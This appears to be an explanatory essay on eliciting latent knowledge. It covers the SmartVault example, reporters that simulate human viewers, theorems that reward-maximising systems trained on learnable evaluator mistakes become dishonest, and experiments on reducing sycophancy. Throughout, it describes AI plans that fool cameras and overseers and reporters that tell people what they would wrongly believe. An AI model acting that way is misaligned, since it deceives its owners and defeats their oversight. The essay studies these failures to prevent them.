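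Some plans produce a good video by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. Extra cameras help only until the AI finds a plan that fools them all. But the predictor couldn't predict what a tampered camera would show unless its internal state reflected the tampering. The builders therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on scenes simple enough that people can be sure of the answers.

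This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor records what is at every position in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude from them.

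| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| A thief openly takes it | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" | No |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its errors, but neither the human simulator nor the direct translator makes any on these training scenes. If people mislabel even a few scenes in a predictable way, training favours the human simulator, because only the simulator reproduces their mistakes.

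The difference becomes more serious when the AI searches for good plans. Suppose that, out of a million possible plans, 10 keep the diamond safe and 30 only appear to. An AI that relied on a human simulator would accept all 40, and a plan picked at random from these would fail three times out of four. An AI that relied on a direct translator would accept only the 10 that work.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to obtain better training data. In one, a trusted person operates the vault, deliberately fools the other viewers, and then supplies the true answer. This would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter that imitated an unusually thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a person could invent, would still get full marks on this data. It would fail only on tricks that no person could understand.

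AI assistants could teach people more about the world, so that fewer tricks were beyond their understanding. But training a network may find useful regularities more easily than any method can explain them to people, and then people would never catch up. The builders could also search directly for the model that would best help people predict, and have people adopt it. In the worst case, that model would have no variable for "diamond", and the builders would face the ontology identification problem again.

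Another approach is to favour a reporter for something other than accuracy, such as simplicity. This may not select the direct translator. A human simulator has to include a model of how people reason, but that model stays the same size however complicated the predictor becomes, while the translation may keep growing. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the SmartVault, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a direct translator distinguishes situations that look the same on camera. However, a reporter could also earn this reward by adding randomness to its answers.

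*Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that this is difficult because a human simulator is also a map between the two models. It translates the observations correctly and fills in everything else as a person would, so a search for any map that fits could find the simulator.

These arguments do not show that a real system would become a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues want methods that will still work for systems far more capable than people, so they reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case where it fails, even if it might work most of the time.

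### When an honest answer is true

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned parts of this argument into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it says what is the case, and honest if it gives the value that the system itself considers most probable. If Y is the variable in question and o is what the system observes, the answer y is honest when

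P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible value y′,

where the probabilities come from the system's own model.

A football referee can give an honest answer that is false. Suppose the referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and, with no better information, repeats one of their rare mistakes. Or suppose the linesmen are always right, but the referee overrules them because of a false belief that they have taken bribes. In the second case, the referee had the correct information but misjudged how reliable its source was.

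The researchers prove that honest and truthful answers coincide when the system's observations determine the right answer with certainty and the system adapts to changes so well that, by Richens and Everitt's theorem, its causal model is nearly accurate. The system then always gives the true answer the highest probability. The theorem's restrictions on the environment also apply here.

If developers could always reward true answers, they would also be rewarding honest ones. In practice, a person or an instrument has to determine which answers are true. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer supplying the labels.

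Suppose the system estimates a 95% chance that a piece of code has a flaw, but it is a kind of flaw that the engineer overlooks four times out of five. If the engineer always passes sound code, the chance of the label "correct" is

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.81.

The answer "correct" will therefore earn the reward 81% of the time, although the system assigns it a very low probability of being true. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer mislabelled 10% of all code at random, "incorrect" would earn the reward 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the time.

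The overlooked flaw is a learnable mistake, meaning the system can predict that the engineer's verdict will differ from the truth. For the same kinds of environment as before, the researchers prove that if the training data contain learnable mistakes, every system that earns the highest possible reward simulates the evaluator and is dishonest. The proof covers only these systems, so a real network might fail to learn the engineer's blind spots and be more honest as a result.

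Removing the mistakes from the training data is not enough. Suppose the engineer labels all the training code correctly but would miss subtle flaws in other code. Predicting whether code is correct and predicting the engineer's verdict then earn the same reward in training. If the training method does not distinguish between systems that perform equally well, it may produce the one that simulates the engineer.

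This second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that honesty isn't certain, but doesn't establish how likely dishonesty is. Its condition also leaves developers ways to try to get honesty, because real training methods are more likely to produce some solutions than others, and developers can examine a system's activations as well as its answers. But someone would have to show that this tendency favours honest solutions.

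All these results assume that the developers and the system describe the environment with the same variables, and that every question names one of them. When the engineer asks about a "flaw", for example, the system has a variable with exactly that meaning. This assumption sets aside the problem of the diamond and the ghosts. Without it, we can't apply the definition of honesty, because a system with no variable for Y has no most probable value of Y to report. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this. The reassuring theorem therefore doesn't yet apply to a system whose ontology differs from ours. The risk of simulation remains, since it arises even when the developers and the system use the same variables.

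### Interpreting feedback from someone who is mistaken

If developers know what an evaluator overlooks, they can account for it when interpreting the evaluator's judgements. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand only appeared to grasp the ball because it was between the ball and the camera. Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that these rewards were still informative. Someone who knew that the viewers believed the hand was grasping the ball could conclude that they wanted it to do so.

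In their theory, a person's ontology is a list of features, and each piece of behaviour has each feature to some degree. The real value of the behaviour to the person, G, and the score the person gives it, S, are

G = Σ λᵢRᵢ and S = Σ εᵢRᵢ,

where λᵢ is how strongly the behaviour really has feature i, εᵢ is how strongly the person believes it does, and Rᵢ is how much the person values that feature. The developers use the scores and the beliefs to work out the values, then apply those values to the real features.

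Here is a simplified version of the paper's example about code. An engineer scores two working programs, both of which have a security hole.

| Program | Real features | What the engineer believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works, has a hole | Works | 1 |
| 2 | Works, has a hole | Works, has a hole | −4 |

The score for program 1 shows that working code is worth 1, and the score for program 2 shows that a hole is worth −5. Program 1 is therefore worth 1 − 5 = −4 to the engineer, even though the engineer scored it 1. If the developers had only program 1, any value for a hole would fit the score, and they might even infer that the engineer likes security holes. They need only one case in which the engineer notices the hole to interpret all the cases in which the engineer misses it.

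More generally, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the person has at some point believed they saw. The person can be wrong about many cases as long as their beliefs are varied enough.

Developers don't have a list of anyone's features, so Lang and Forré ask when a system's own features could replace them. It is enough that one table of weights, Ψ, translates both the system's description of the behaviour and its description of what the person believes:

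λ = Ψλ̂ and ε = Ψε̂,

where the hats mark the system's versions. If the system's version also leaves no ambiguity, any values that reproduce the person's scores will judge all behaviour correctly. For example, a system might have separate features for two kinds of security hole, while the engineer just thinks of "holes". Adding the two features gives the engineer's concept. The engineer's beliefs must translate in the same way, so if the engineer notices only one of the two holes, the system has to represent that too.

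A weighted sum of a system's features can't translate every concept. Suppose a guard counts a vault as open only when both of its locks are undone, and a system represents each lock separately. One undone lock must add nothing to the sum, so two undone locks also add nothing. The translation works only if the system also has a feature for both locks being undone.

The theory assumes that people's values add up across features and that people can give exact scores. It also shows that a representation of human beliefs can be used honestly. A human simulator gives the viewer's beliefs as its answer, while this method uses them as evidence about what the viewer wants.

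### Experiments on eliciting what a model represents

Some evidence suggests that language models have information that their answers leave out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies in which researchers could predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, even when the text was misleading. This is encouraging, but a probe trained on human-labelled statements may have learned to detect what people believe, which is the same weakness the SmartVault's reporter has.

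In other work, strong models trained on labels from weaker ones avoided some of the weaker models' errors, so training on flawed judgements doesn't necessarily reproduce every flaw. Simple, systematic errors, such as a tendency to reward agreement with the user, are harder to avoid.

In August 2026, Harris and colleagues tested a way to reduce such errors. They labelled each training example with a description of the evaluator behind it. At test time, they used a label describing a better evaluator than any in the training data and checked whether the model's behaviour improved accordingly.

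One experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on political articles that all had a progressive or conservative slant, with labels naming the slant. The model then wrote articles under the new label "unbiased", and another model judged how evenly they treated opposing sides. The share of even-handed articles was 64.8% after training with correct labels, 49.4% with shuffled labels, and 49.8% without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so correct labels prevented a little less than half of the drop caused by the slanted articles.

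The other experiment had Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Accepting it earned s points, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label indicated how suggestible the evaluator was. The test used a label for an evaluator who could not be swayed.

| Training | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
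|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages combine two different outcomes. In six of the nine training runs with correct labels, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, while in the other three it remained about as likely to agree as before.

The scoring rule makes this test easier than the SmartVault. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already scored higher than accepting it, so a model that used the labels had examples in which the truth got a better score. The SmartVault's builders have no such examples for tricks that nobody can detect. They also couldn't write accurate labels for mistakes they don't know they are making. A model told to satisfy a perfect evaluator might answer as a very careful person would, and still be wrong about anything that even careful people miss.

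### The price of a better picture

Christiano and colleagues describe an attack on the SmartVault that people can't detect. It might exploit a fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's memory, under conditions that look harmless to any human expert. The table shows what three kinds of system could do about it.

| The system's model | Its reporter | Could it plan the attack? | Could it warn people? |
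|---|---|---|---|
| Only the variables people use | Either kind | No | No |
| More accurate than people's | Human simulator | Yes | No |
| More accurate than people's | Direct translator | Yes | Yes |

A system that represents the world only as humans perceive it may honestly report that the diamond is safe when it is gone. Its one advantage is that it can't use the transistor-level trick that hides the loss against its own owners. This matters a lot if the system itself is the main danger, but much less if thieves understand transistors better than the system does.

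Improving the system's model without improving its reporter can leave the owners worse off, because the system can find plans that fool them and they can't tell from its answers that it has. So the case for a model that represents the world more accurately than people do depends partly on whether its builders can get a direct translator, at least when the system chooses actions as well as making predictions.

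To avoid the human simulator, builders could train the reporter on measurements instead of human judgements, for example by opening the vault after each trial and testing the stone with an instrument. This would catch fakes that fool people and penalise a reporter that imitates those people's judgements. But a reporter could learn to predict the instrument's reading instead of whether the diamond is present, and the two would differ for any fake that passes the test. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" because their theorems apply to any evaluator that can be wrong.

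Builders could also try to keep human beliefs out of the system so that it couldn't simulate a person, but it would then misread people's instructions and feedback, a danger described in the work on concept alignment.
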